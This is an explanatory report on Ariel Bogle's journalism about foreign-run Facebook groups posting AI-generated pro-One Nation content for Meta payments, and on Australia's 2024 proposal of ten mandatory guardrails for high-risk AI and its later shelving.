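# Ariel Bogle's reporting on generative AI and Australia's debate over AI regulation

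## Who is Ariel Bogle, and what has she reported about AI?

Ariel Bogle is an investigations reporter at Guardian Australia, the Australian edition of the British newspaper. She writes about technology, law, extremism and deception online. In June and August 2026 she published two investigations into Facebook groups where overseas creators earn money by posting political material for Australians, some of it AI-generated.

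By then, Australia had been debating how to regulate AI for several years. In September 2024 the federal government proposed legal duties for organisations that develop or deploy "high-risk" AI, meaning AI whose use or capability could seriously harm people or society. Bogle's Facebook stories were not about that proposal, but they are a good test case for it because they describe a real use of AI in Australian politics.

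Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to instructions. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. RMIT University's newsletter *The Repost #10* (2026) reproduces an AI-generated picture of Pauline Hanson, the senator who leads the anti-immigration party One Nation, lecturing angrily with an Australian flag draped around her. The picture is a deepfake because Hanson is a real person and the scene never happened. Plenty of generated material isn't a deepfake, such as an AI-made clip of a flag flapping in the wind, which depicts nobody.

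An engagement farm is a page or group whose operators collect reactions, comments and views to make money from them. They can do this without AI, by copying a political party's posts or writing provocative ones by hand, and they don't need to care about the politics. AI-generated images give them another cheap source of posts. Other Australian reporters had written about engagement farming with AI images before Bogle did. RMIT wrote in March 2026 that the ABC's verification team had just found a cluster of foreign-run Facebook accounts sharing misleading and AI-generated images with Australians.

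### From technology reporter to investigations

The earliest job listed in Bogle's published biographies is at Future Tense in Washington, a project of the magazine Slate, the think tank New America and Arizona State University about how new technologies change the way people live. She was an associate editor there and then at Mashable in Australia, where she covered technology, according to a contributor's note from that period, Brandknew's *Ariel Bogle*. Her book publisher, Ultimo Press, gives the fullest account of her later jobs in *Cam Wilson & Ariel Bogle*. It lists her as a former technology editor of The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, and a former technology reporter at the ABC, the national public broadcaster.

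At the ABC she concentrated on surveillance, online culture and disinformation, according to World Science Festival Brisbane's speaker biography, *Ariel Bogle*. It also mentions an award for a three-part radio series on health misinformation. She has also won a Walkley Award, the best-known prize in Australian journalism, according to the publisher Hardie Grant's page, *Ariel Bogle*, which doesn't name the winning story.

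None of these biographies mentions AI. *The 9pm Conspiracy Nation with Ariel Bogle and Cam Wilson*, Stilgherrian's September 2025 podcast page, links to a first-person description that doesn't mention it either, in which Bogle gives her focus as "technology, law and the internet". She is a reporter on online deception rather than an AI correspondent, and AI-generated material turned up in what she was already covering.

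Ariel Bogle wrote *Conspiracy Nation* with the journalist Cam Wilson, and Ultimo Press published it on 29 July 2025. According to the bookseller's listing, Readings' *Conspiracy Nation* (2025), the book covers the Port Arthur massacre of 1996 and the myths around it, QAnon, "wellness" influencers, "sovereign citizen" gurus, and the delusions behind the Wieambilla murders of 2022, in which the killers shot two police officers and a neighbour on a rural property in Queensland. Bogle and Wilson did much of the work at rallies, in homes, in courtrooms and in private chat rooms.

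Reviewers have taken different things from it. Young (2025), in *The stories we tell about ourselves*, treats it as a study of how a story can take lasting hold of someone. Tan (2026), in *Pilled to the gills*, begins with a problem for the whole genre, which the media researcher Whitney Phillips calls the "oxygen of amplification": coverage of fringe material, even hostile coverage, gives it reach and legitimacy. Reporters who write about AI-made propaganda face the same problem, since explaining it usually means showing it to more people.

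Bogle co-wrote *Conspiracy Nation* with Cameron Wilson, who is now the ABC's national AI reporter, so readers could easily credit her with his reporting on AI policy. His site, *Cameron Wilson*, lists his stories from July and August 2026 on police use of AI surveillance, Anthropic's data-centre plans in Australia and the country's readiness for rogue AI.

### The record on AI, in date order

Bogle's known work on AI-generated content consists of three items, plus a related earlier policy report on paid online manipulation. The evidence for the policy report is *Ariel Bogle*, her author page at the research library APO. The evidence for the Guardian stories is a media directory's page, also titled *Ariel Bogle*, which gives each story's headline and month, with a summary written by someone else.

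| Date | Work | Where AI comes in | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | *Influence for hire*, a policy report | Not mentioned in the library's description | APO lists her as an author |
| September 2025 | Post about the March for Australia video | AI-made clips of flags on either side of real footage | Her own post |
| June 2026 | Guardian investigation of pro-One Nation Facebook groups | AI-generated images among the posts | Third-party summary in *Ariel Bogle* |
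| August 2026 | Guardian story about an Indonesian creator who posts for money | Posts that are often AI-generated | Third-party summary in *Ariel Bogle* |

*Influence for hire*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, is relevant here although it does not cover AI. It examines a regional market in online manipulation through cases in the Philippines, Indonesia, Taiwan and Australia. The sellers range from content farms to expensive public relations agencies, and the report argues that a surplus of cheap digital labour draws them to the region.

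The report covers two different businesses, campaigns for hire and content farms. Coda Story, which covered the report in August 2021, described a hired campaign that flooded Twitter in November 2020 with an Indonesian hashtag meaning "What's up with the BBC". The content farms made money from traffic, which they attracted with unoriginal, low-quality articles and videos, so they needed no client or political aim. They closely resemble what experts in the 2026 Facebook stories call engagement farms, and both involve Indonesian labour.

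*Influence for hire*, published on the institute's commentary site, The Strategist, noted that Facebook had already discussed this market in a threat report. It also noted that the company's head of security policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, had raised the growth of disinformation for hire with an Australian parliamentary committee. When Bogle reported again on paid political posting in 2026, by then involving generated images, the trade was at least five years old.

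APO credits her with three more reports. One is about how right-wing extremists in Australia raise money online. The other two are about Chinese propaganda on Xinjiang, one covering its spread through state-linked networks on Twitter and YouTube and the other its spread through foreign social media influencers. APO's descriptions don't mention AI, but all three reports are about who funds or organises online content.

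It is harder to tell whether Bogle reported on facial recognition. In July 2020 the ABC obtained documents about the Australian Federal Police and Clearview AI, a company whose software searches for faces among billions of photos taken from social media without consent. Bogle covered surveillance at the ABC, but the version republished by The New Daily, *Documents reveal AFP’s use of controversial facial recognition technology Clearview AI* (2020), credits the ABC and no individual reporter, so it can't be counted as her work. She may well have written more at the ABC on facial recognition, or on automated decisions by government, but only bylined stories would establish that.

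### The March for Australia video

The clearest example of Bogle examining AI-made material herself is her September 2025 post about a TikTok video that had reputedly inspired the March for Australia, the anti-immigration rallies held in several cities on 31 August that year. The video mixed AI-made clips of flags with real footage, which she matched to the Cronulla riots of December 2005, when thousands gathered at a beach in southern Sydney and some of them attacked people they took to be Middle Eastern.

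To match footage this way, a reporter finds an earlier recording whose date and place are known, then checks whether both show the same people in the same positions and the same signs, from the same camera angle. If they do, the reporter can assign the known date and place to the unlabelled shot. Anyone with both recordings can repeat the comparison, so it is stronger evidence than a reporter's impression that something looks familiar.

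This is different from detecting AI. Detection software could have correctly identified the flags as generated, but it would have found nothing in the riot footage, which was genuine. Yet that footage changes the video's meaning. The generated flags are generic patriotic decoration, but putting pictures of a racist riot between them connects the coming march to a particular day of violence, whether or not a viewer recognises it. A viewer who hears only that the video is "AI" might also wrongly assume that the riot scenes are synthetic.

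The check establishes where some of the pictures came from, but not who assembled the video, which program made the flags, or whether the video brought anyone to the rallies. Showing that it did would require testimony from organisers and marchers, or data on how the video spread beforehand.

In her Guardian investigations, Bogle also tends to rely on documents and other material that exists independently of anyone's account of it. According to the *Ariel Bogle* directory, her June 2026 story on the "less lethal" weapons that Australian police use against protesters combined protest footage, tender documents, court records, inquests and police data. Police forces often refused to disclose manufacturers, models or rules of use, so she had to use other records to fill the gaps. Her reporting on children charged over extremist material used court records, and her stories on immigration detention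 drew on internal documents and a regulator's findings. In the June Facebook investigation, the Guardian also put its findings to Meta and to One Nation.

### How much weight the record can bear

AI is a minor part of Bogle's work, judging by the directory's 22 entries for March to August 2026. Two mention AI-generated content, and both are about what people posted on Facebook rather than about AI companies or law. Seven concern extremism and violent online networks, four concern immigration detention, and the rest include police weapons, a proposed cryptocurrency resort in Timor-Leste and the death of a homeless man in Sydney. Two of the entries are live news blogs, which several reporters usually share.

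The directory lists Bogle under the United Kingdom, with criminal justice and courts as her main beat, so it is a poor guide to how she would describe herself. Its summaries are good enough to establish that a story exists and roughly what it reported, but they are a weak basis for anything that depends on exact wording.

The list also covers only six months, starting in March 2026, so it could not include stories from 2023, 2024 or 2025. Bogle may have written a Guardian story on chatbots, the government's AI consultations or the 2024 proposal, but none is known, so there is currently no basis for crediting her with one.

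Ariel Bogle's stories are easier to find than her opinions. The August 2026 summary, for instance, includes an argument that Meta's payments encourage creators to post provocative political content, but that argument comes from researchers she quoted. Quoting them suggests that she thought the argument was worth hearing, not necessarily that she agreed with it. Similarly, a March 2026 headline on the laws used against children contains the words "On balance this is a bad law" in quotation marks, so this may not be her own view. Opinions are harder to attribute in podcasts. The directory summarises an April 2026 episode, in which a Guardian host interviewed her about those laws, as arguing that the legislation may be too broad, but it doesn't separate what she said from what the host said.

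Bogle states her views on disinformation most clearly in *Australia's Conspiracy Problem*, an interview she gave with her co-author, Wilson. Asked for their main recommendation to government, they said they were "not sure we have a great solution". They thought the underlying problem was mistrust that already existed in Australia. They thought governments should be more transparent and accountable, improve people's material conditions and stop scapegoating outsiders for political convenience. They also wanted the media to acknowledge its part in targeting vulnerable groups with conspiratorial language.

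That answer is that people believe false things partly because institutions have given them reasons for distrust. It doesn't concern AI or propose a rule for platforms or software. Someone who holds that view could support strict AI regulation or consider it irrelevant, and Bogle and Wilson did not say which position they take.

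## What did her 2026 investigations find about AI-generated political content?

In June 2026 Bogle reported on 14 large public Facebook groups that support One Nation. Overseas creators, particularly in Indonesia and India, appeared to run most of them or to supply much of their content. The Guardian uses the term "meme factories" for overseas creators who mass-produce political posts because a platform pays them.

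The groups posted outrage bait, anti-Muslim content, AI-generated images and material copied from One Nation. Experts said the groups might be engagement farms, which could earn money from advertising, subscriptions or other payments on the platform.

Bogle also linked one group to an account that posed as the MP David Farley and promoted cryptocurrency investment advice. Farley had won his seat weeks earlier, becoming One Nation's first elected member of the federal lower house, according to the Narrandera Argus' *New One Nation MP reels at fiery Canberra baptism*. Unlike engagement farmers, who seek money from Meta, an impersonator who gives investment advice is presumably after the group members' own money. This kind of impersonation also doesn't require AI, since a name and a photograph are enough.

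Meta removed the account after the Guardian contacted it, and said it would review the findings for breaches of its policies. One Nation said people had been impersonating its members for years, but declined to answer detailed questions.

### Adira and the Indonesian trade

In August, Bogle and Aqwam F. Hanifan published an interview with one of the creators, an Indonesian woman named Adira. According to Drecksler's (2026) summary in *Meta's creator program pays Indonesian accounts*, she lives in West Java and posts AI-generated images and questions about Islam in groups devoted to Hanson and the late American activist Charlie Kirk. She finds these groups through Facebook's recommendations and through Indonesian chat groups where creators share tips on which Facebook groups pay best.

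"We are just seeking dollars," Adira said in a passage that DW Innovation (2026) quoted, adding that "the Pauline group has great dollars". She told the reporters that she didn't follow politics in either country and didn't know who led them. Her account directly states a motive that Bogle had to infer in June from what the groups posted, though it comes from only one creator.

Many people have the same incentive. NextBillion's *Creators are Cashing in on a "Facebook Renaissance"* (2026) reports that Meta's payment scheme grew from under 3 million participants to 12 million in just over a year, and that Indonesian-language accounts made up nearly 15% of the total in January 2026, or almost 1.8 million accounts. Most of these presumably have nothing to do with politics. Small payments matter to many of the people running them. Inside Indonesia's *The economics of content creation* reports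 that about 8 million Indonesians treated content creation as their main occupation in 2024, with an income equivalent to 63% of the national minimum wage.

Indonesia also has an older trade in political posting, carried out by workers known as "buzzers". Ika Idris, a public policy researcher quoted in Monash University's *Inside the World of Indonesia's Social Media 'buzzers'*, prefers to call them amplifiers. They push hashtags or write their own posts carrying the same message. Buzzers who work for an election campaign resemble the hired campaigners in *Influence for hire*, while Adira is closer to the content farms it describes. The August story covered both kinds of work, judging by Ara's newspaper column *How many million dollars does Zuckerberg pay for noise?* (2026), which distinguishes state propaganda campaigns from posting purely for money.

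It is hard to tell the two apart from outside. The Lowy Institute's *Foreign interference and Indonesia's buzzer networks* calls attribution "frustratingly elusive" even with new data from X. Platforms also struggle to explain their own conclusions. Google removed thousands of Indonesia-linked YouTube channels, some of them pro-government. When Indonesian officials asked why, the company reportedly conceded that its findings lacked sufficient explanation, according to The Star's *What the mass purge of Indonesia-linked YouTube channels says* (2026).

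### How one post earns money

*Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026) explains that Meta created its content monetisation scheme in 2024 by merging several older ones. The scheme is invitation-only and pays creators according to how their public videos, Stories, photos and text posts perform. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) puts Facebook's payments to creators at nearly US$3 billion in 2025, with 60% going to short videos, called Reels. That leaves about US$1.2 billion for everything else, including still images like Adira's.

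In a hypothetical case, a creator asks an image generator for a picture of Hanson in front of an Australian flag and captions it with a question about banning the burqa. She doesn't need to know much about Australia, and she can get help. *Hate for profit* (2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) investigation into a Sri Lankan network, describes an online course whose teacher used ChatGPT to find trending topics and make posts about them.

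She posts the picture in a public pro-Hanson group. Facebook doesn't pay for views of non-public content, so she wouldn't be paid for views in a private group. People outside the group may also see the picture. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) report that posts from sources users had no connection to rose from 8% of views in Facebook's main feed in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023.

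Some viewers react, and some argue in the comments. According to Facebook's guidance for creators (2026), reactions, comments and shares can all boost a post's distribution, so an argument about Islam is useful to her whichever side wins. This is probably one reason so many of the posts are questions. The questions may also be an attempt to avoid Facebook's moderation tools, as they appeared to Anthony Klan, who examined three pro-Hanson "news" groups for his site The Klaxon.

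Suppose the picture gets 40,000 views. Facebook pays only for "qualified" views, which exclude repeat views, views shorter than five seconds and views of content that breaks its monetisation policies. If half of them qualify, she has 20,000. Her approximate payment is then:

payment = (qualified views ÷ 1,000) × earnings rate

Creators can see their own earnings rate, but Meta doesn't publish a standard one. The picture would earn $10 at an assumed rate of US$0.50, $2 at $0.10 and $40 at $2. The view count, the qualifying share and the rates are assumptions, and only the rules come from Facebook.

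For comparison, $3 billion divided among 12 million accounts averages $250 each for the year, or 25 such pictures. This is crude because many accounts joined partway through the year and earnings are surely very uneven.

Facebook also says that pay can vary with viewers' region. Advertisers generally pay more to reach people in rich countries, which may be part of what Adira meant by "great dollars". That difference would explain why someone in West Java would post for Australians rather than for a local audience.

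Using AI doesn't necessarily disqualify a creator. Creator Fast Track, a related program that guarantees established creators three months of pay, accepts AI-generated material if it is original to the creator, according to The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month*. Meta says inflammatory content about immigration may earn less or nothing, but ISD found that the company enforced this policy poorly.

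Cinque points out that separate rules govern staying on Facebook, spreading widely and earning money. By August, Meta said it had suspended seven of the 14 groups Bogle had identified. The suspensions removed places to post but did not in themselves cut off the creators' pay, and someone like Adira can ask a chat group where to go next.

Pages that Meta stops paying may later be paid again. What To Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) followed 290 pages, each of which a Bosnian fact-checking organisation had checked at least ten times. Meta had enrolled 51 of them in a payment scheme at some point, and 84% of the accounts it later cut off regained access, more than half within a month. Meta may act differently in Australia.

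### What other investigators found

Two news agencies had already found a similar business run from Vietnam. In *The fake political news pages fooling countless Aussies*, written for AAP FactCheck, the fact-checking arm of the Australian Associated Press, Reinwald (2026) investigated pages posing as Australian news outlets. The international agency AFP found sports fan pages that had moved into Australian politics, and The Star published its report as *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics*. The table lists both reports alongside ABC NEWS Verify's March 2026 investigation and the two studies from outside Australia.

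| Investigation | Sample | Method | Apparent income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiResta and Goldstein, 2024 | 125 pages with at least 50 AI-generated images each | Looked for repeated captions, shared links and changes of name | Ad-filled websites and scams for many, unclear for others |
| ISD, November 2025 | 89 pages and 39 groups aimed at Britain | Started with a small cluster, followed its connections and checked each account by hand | Meta's scheme and an online course |
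| ABC NEWS Verify, as told by RMIT, March 2026 | About 370 images from 14 accounts in one week | Analysed who appeared in the images and how | Mostly ad-filled fake news sites, also Meta's scheme |
| AAP, by Reinwald, March 2026 | Three pages with over 36,000 followers in total | Checked managers' locations, past names and shared contact details | An ad-filled website |
| AFP, in The Star, April 2026 | More than a dozen sports and human-interest pages | Checked managers' locations and ran AI detectors on linked articles | Ad-filled websites |

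Several of these operators took over an existing audience instead of building one. The page using the name The Australian had once been a fan page for the British soap *Emmerdale*, and it linked to a website still called soapspoiler.net. DiResta and Goldstein found a touring band's page that changed its name, switched to AI-generated images and gained about 300,000 followers in a week. One page in the Sri Lankan network had belonged to a Mexican church.

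Unlike Adira, the Vietnamese pages earned money from advertisements on websites they linked to in the comments, so they didn't need Meta to pay them. Meta removed 13 pages after AFP contacted it in March, but in October 2026 Elmas reported in *Foreign disinformation network targets Australians with fake breaking news* that Vietnamese-run pages were still multiplying.

ISD has the best evidence on motive, because the Sri Lankan operator documented his own business. His training videos recommended political topics as the quickest to go viral and explained how to collect Meta's payments. On the day of a huge anti-migrant rally in London, he asked the people managing his "UK pages" to report their reach. Some pages in the network occasionally posted in favour of immigration, which would be odd for a campaign committed to opposing it.

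The Australian evidence about who is responsible is weaker. Facebook shows which countries a page's managers are in, and for The Australian it listed 12 people in Vietnam, but AFP couldn't independently verify where the pages it examined came from. Ken Gamble, a cybercrime investigator whom Reinwald interviewed, thought profit was the likely aim but warned that it would be premature to rule out "other actors or sinister motivations". Klan had less evidence. One of the groups he examined had a single administrator, who gave his location as Amsterdam and whose profile picture looked AI-generated. But a frequent poster in two of the groups called herself a "konten kreator", Indonesian for "content creator".

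A One Nation spokesperson told AFP that the Vietnamese pages were "a clear case of foreign interference". The pages were foreign and did interfere by putting false stories in front of voters, but the term usually suggests a government or other political sponsor, and none of these investigations identified one.

Being paid by Meta doesn't show that someone is indifferent to politics, either. EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules* reports that the March for Australia group registered a page in Meta's scheme in December 2025. The payments are stronger evidence of a profit motive when combined with other evidence, such as Adira's interview or the Sri Lankan training videos.

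All of these investigators started with accounts that already looked suspicious, so none of them can say what share of Australian political content is foreign or AI-generated. Norwegian fact-checkers came closer to measuring such a share, but only for one Norwegian Facebook group. Bråthen (2026), in *Utenlandske Facebook-sider sprer innhold om norsk politikk*, reports that 233 foreign-run pages accounted for nearly 80% of the group's reactions. The business is still spreading. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes more than 500 Facebook pages and 39 websites that make money from hostility to immigrants and Muslims in the United States.

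### What AI adds, and what the money adds

This business is even older than the content farms in *Influence for hire*. DiResta and Goldstein recall the Macedonian teenagers who in 2016 used eye-catching fake news on Facebook to send readers to websites that earned money from Google ads. They had the same motive but did the work by hand.

AI mostly lets creators make posts at almost no cost, so they can publish dozens and rely on the few that do well. The Australian posted about 11 times a day in March 2026. One of the groups that Klan examined, with about 7,400 members, received 2,762 posts in a month, though not all of those were AI-generated. AI also lets creators show scenes that nobody could have photographed, such as Hanson collapsing in parliament.

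Elmas (2026), in *Fake One Nation rally clips shared by disinformation page*, describes AI-generated videos of One Nation rallies that had tens of thousands of views and that some viewers thought were real, despite visible signs that they were fake. Banners read "ONATION" and "ONEE NAATION", some of the crowd waved Spanish flags, and several videos still carried the logos of Google's AI tools.

It is less clear that AI makes posts more popular. The Sri Lankan teacher claimed that AI-generated reels go viral up to ten times faster, but he was selling a course. His network's most popular AI-generated image, of soldiers at the cliffs of Dover, got 123,000 likes, so generated images can do well. But the network didn't need them to reach a large audience. Its most successful post, with 8.3 million views, showed the London rally, which really happened.

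The money matters more to Adira than the AI. Without AI image generators, she could still post questions about Islam and copy One Nation's own material, though she would probably produce less. By her own account, she would have no reason to post about Hanson without the payments. If the payments stopped, the Vietnamese operators would still have their advertising websites and the cheap text and images that fill them.

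### Did the posts change anyone's vote?

None of these investigations shows that the pages influenced votes. Location data can show where a page's managers are, and interviews and payment records can show why they post, but these sources don't show how readers voted.

People contacted Hanson's office to ask about her health after seeing false stories about it in the posts. In Britain, two politicians from the anti-immigration party Reform UK shared content from the Sri Lankan network. These cases show that real people saw the material and some believed it, but changing how someone votes is much harder.

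Researchers at RedBridge, an Australian firm that runs focus groups with voters, think the influence is real. In The Point's *Call it what it is* (2026), one of them writes that participants have repeated near-identical pro-Hanson lines for months. RedBridge's *One Nation* describes a sophisticated, transnational information operation behind Hanson's image and treats the AI-generated accounts as one part of it.

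The focus groups are weak evidence for this. People could have picked up the same lines from Hanson's speeches, from television or from One Nation's own posts, which the Facebook groups copied. RedBridge also says voters were already furious about living standards and public services, which alone could explain much of One Nation's rise.

The timing doesn't show whether the posts persuaded anyone either. Klan notes that One Nation's surge in the polls coincided with the flood of pro-Hanson posts. But creators post about whatever gets engagement, so Hanson's growing popularity would have attracted them even if their posts persuaded nobody. Much of their audience had also already joined a pro-Hanson group, and reaction counts don't show how many of those reacting can vote in Australia.

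To measure the posts' effect, researchers would need to randomise who sees them. RMIT describes a similar experiment on X that assigned American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became nearly 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, such as immigration and crime. This is good evidence that a feed can shift political opinions, but the experiment tested X's whole algorithm rather than AI-generated posts, and it didn't measure votes. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on the pro-Hanson groups.

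## What rules did Australia propose for high-risk AI, and what became of them?

In 2024, the federal government proposed ten duties, called mandatory guardrails, for high-risk AI, but it never made them law. The legislation it now plans for 2027 focuses on data centres and the companies behind the most powerful AI models.

### From discussion paper to proposal

In mid-2023 the government published a discussion paper on how Australia should deal with the risks of AI. It received 510 submissions, according to *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report on AI. The government published an interim response on 17 January 2024, according to *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*, a summary by the law firm Corrs.

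In that response, the government concluded that existing laws did too little to prevent harm and that voluntary commitments from companies weren't enough. It also thought most uses of AI, such as planning parcel deliveries, were low-risk and should continue largely unimpeded, so it needed a way to separate out the risky uses.

In February 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, announced a temporary expert group to advise on rules for high-risk AI. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) names four of its members: the professors Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, and Bill Simpson-Young of the research organisation Gradient. On 5 September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the government's proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), and gave the public four weeks to respond.

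### What counted as high-risk

The department proposed that AI could be high-risk because of how people would use it, or because it was so capable that nobody could foresee all its uses.

To judge a use, an organisation would consider possible harm to:

- people's human rights
- their physical or mental health and safety
- their legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
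- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law

It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm could be, and how likely, without a scoring formula. The department thought a service that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it affects access to work and could discriminate. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably wouldn't be high-risk.

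The European Union and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses. A list is easier for a business to check, but it can include harmless software in a listed field and miss new uses. The department preferred principles but asked whether it should add a list.

The department was less settled on how to treat general-purpose models, which people can use or adapt for many tasks. It proposed to apply the guardrails to all of them, but it also described the category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models and asked whether to set a threshold based on computing power, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations. These options would produce very different laws, because a small model that can translate, summarise and write emails meets the department's definition of general-purpose but could fall far below either threshold. In its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails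 for AI*, the Reserve Bank of Australia also asked the department to clarify how it was defining these models.

### The ten duties, applied to a hiring tool

The department divided the duties between developers, who build or adapt AI, and deployers, who use or supply it to provide a product or service. Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and decides who gets an interview, and a retailer buys it. The software company is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. Their duties would look roughly like this:

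| Guardrail | Software company | Retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Be accountable | Publish who is responsible for compliance and how | Publish who oversees the tool in use |
| 2. Manage risks | Find ways the tool could harm applicants and reduce them | Follow the instructions and manage risks in its own hiring |
| 3. Protect systems and data | Check the quality and origin of the training data and store it securely | Check and protect any data it adds |
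| 4. Test and monitor | Test the tool before sale and keep improving it | Watch for new problems |
| 5. Keep people in control | Design the tool so that a person can understand it and intervene | Train the recruiters who oversee it |
| 6. Tell people about AI | Make it possible to label AI-generated content, where feasible | Tell applicants that AI informs the decision, and try to label generated content |
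| 7. Let people challenge outcomes | No separate duty | Set up a complaints process |
| 8. Share information | Explain the tool's abilities, limits and risks to the retailer | Report problems to the software company |
| 9. Keep records | Document the design, data and testing | Record how it uses the tool |
| 10. Show compliance | Complete an assessment before sale | Possibly arrange a new assessment if it retrains the tool |

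Say the software company tests the tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equivalent qualifications, and it selects 30% of the men and 18% of the women. The company would have to look for the cause, which might be training data from an employer that had mostly hired men, and then remove or reduce the problem. But the department didn't specify how small the gap would have to be before the company could sell the tool, or whether the company could carry out the final assessment itself.

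Suppose the retailer rejects a woman who thinks the tool was biased. The retailer would have to tell her that AI had informed the decision, give her enough information to contest it and have someone handle her complaint. The guardrails wouldn't entitle her to the job or to compensation. She would still have to seek those under discrimination law, though the software company's records might help her prove her case.

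Testing the tool before sale might also miss some problems. Carolyn Semmler, a psychology researcher at the University of Adelaide, made this point in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of researchers' comments on the proposal. She said some risks appear only when people work with an AI system and can't be predicted from the model's performance alone. A busy recruiter, for example, might accept every recommendation even with the power to overrule the tool.

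The division of duties is also less clear if the retailer retrains the tool on its own hiring records, because it is then adapting the AI as a developer would. The department asked how much a deployer should be able to change before taking on a developer's duties.

### Three ways to make the duties law

The department set out three legal options, and the choice would have mattered a lot for the hiring tool.

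The government could add the guardrails to existing laws, one field at a time. Employers and regulators already know those laws, but different regulators might adopt different versions of the guardrails, or none. Checks before sale would be possible only in fields where the law already allows them, such as medical devices. The retailer might therefore get new duties under employment law while the software company got none.

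Under a framework law, Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, then amend other laws to refer to those definitions. This would make the rules more consistent. But the definitions would have no force until those amendments passed, and regulators could still act only within their existing remits.

The most ambitious option, an Australian AI Act, would apply directly to both the software company and the retailer, with an independent regulator to enforce it where existing regulators couldn't. The drawbacks were possible duplication and the time and money needed to set up or expand a regulator.

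The government didn't say which option it preferred. In the launch transcript, *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, Husic also declined to say whether there would be fines or when the duties would start. He left enforcement to the consultation.

### The voluntary standard

On the same day, the government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which organisations could use immediately and which carried no penalties. It also has ten guardrails, nine of which closely match the proposed duties. The tenth is to consult the people affected by an organisation's AI, where the mandatory list has the compliance assessment.

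Husic presented the standard as a way for businesses to prepare for the mandatory rules. But the government's own evidence suggested that good intentions weren't enough. According to Allens' *Moving towards responsible AI* (2024), a survey-based index published that day found 78% of organisations believed their AI was in line with Australia's AI ethics principles, which had been available since 2019 and were also voluntary. But Husic said less than a third of businesses were following best practice.

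### Objections and replies

The government had published 275 submissions on the proposal by 17 October 2024, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). In one of them, *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), the Australian Information Industry Association supported clear rules based on risk, provided they were flexible enough for the industry to innovate and grow.

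The department's broad principles were flexible, but they left businesses to judge for themselves whether their AI was high-risk. A fixed list would have been clearer but less flexible.

The department also acknowledged concerns about overlap with existing law. It said an AI Act could exempt cases where an existing law already met the same standard. Canada's draft AI law, for example, left out medical devices because other legislation covered them. The department accepted that keeping records could be a major burden for small businesses, and suggested letting them produce less detailed documents.

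Some businesses worried that Australia's rules would differ from those of other countries. The Australian Institute of Company Directors told the Senate inquiry that the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had recommended against AI rules that were stricter than those overseas or inconsistent with them. The department replied that it had drawn on European and Canadian rules. This only partly answers the objection, because other countries took different approaches. Britain's previous government, for instance, had relied on existing regulators applying five general principles.

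The more basic disagreement was about whether existing law was enough. It is already unlawful for the retailer to discriminate against women, with or without AI, so one could argue that regulators should just enforce that law. But a rejected applicant may not know that AI was involved, and she would struggle to prove what it did. Discrimination law is also usually enforced after someone has lost an opportunity, while the guardrails were meant to make the software company find the problem first. This seems to me the strongest argument for them, although it depends on the tests being good.

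Many researchers agreed that the law needed to change. Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) said in their submission, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, that neither Australia's laws nor its systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose. Lisa Given of RMIT University told Scimex that the voluntary standard was welcome as an interim measure but that mandatory guardrails were needed too. She cited an ABC survey in which a third of businesses using AI hadn't told their employees or customers.

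Vitomir Kovanović of the University of South Australia said there was little clarity about what developers and deployers would have to do, or how the government would enforce it. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, wanted more attention to the most serious risks, including cyber-attacks, biological attacks and loss of control over future AI systems. He thought the main obligations should fall on the companies building the most advanced models, since Australian businesses have little control over how those models work. He also said a four-week consultation favoured well-funded technology companies over civil society.

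The government argued that regulation would also help businesses by making people more willing to use AI. Some evidence supports this. Nicole Gillespie, who studies trust at the University of Queensland, reported that three in four Australians in a 2023 survey said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if its operator had assurance mechanisms, such as monitoring its accuracy. But stated willingness is weaker evidence than a measured increase in use.

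### What the Senate committee heard

The Senate inquiry illustrated why the government might want to compel disclosure. Senators asked Amazon, Google and Meta what they used to train their models. Amazon replied, "we don't disclose specific sources of our training data". Google repeatedly said it used publicly available data. Meta confirmed it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but didn't say whether it had used private messages from Messenger and WhatsApp.

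The Parliament of Australia also cites a Stanford University index that scored AI models on 100 indicators of transparency. In the May 2024 edition, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. The third proposed guardrail would have required developers to disclose their data sources, and the eighth would have required them to describe those sources to deployers, with some protection for trade secrets.

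In its final report in November 2024, the committee recommended a dedicated, economy-wide law for high-risk AI, the most ambitious of the department's options. It wanted a list of high-risk uses alongside the principles, with general-purpose models explicitly included in the list.

### How the guardrails disappeared

The government didn't follow that recommendation. Husic left the industry portfolio in May 2025, and Tim Ayres took over. In August the Productivity Commission advised the government to treat AI-specific law as a last resort and to pause work on the guardrails while it looked for gaps in existing law.

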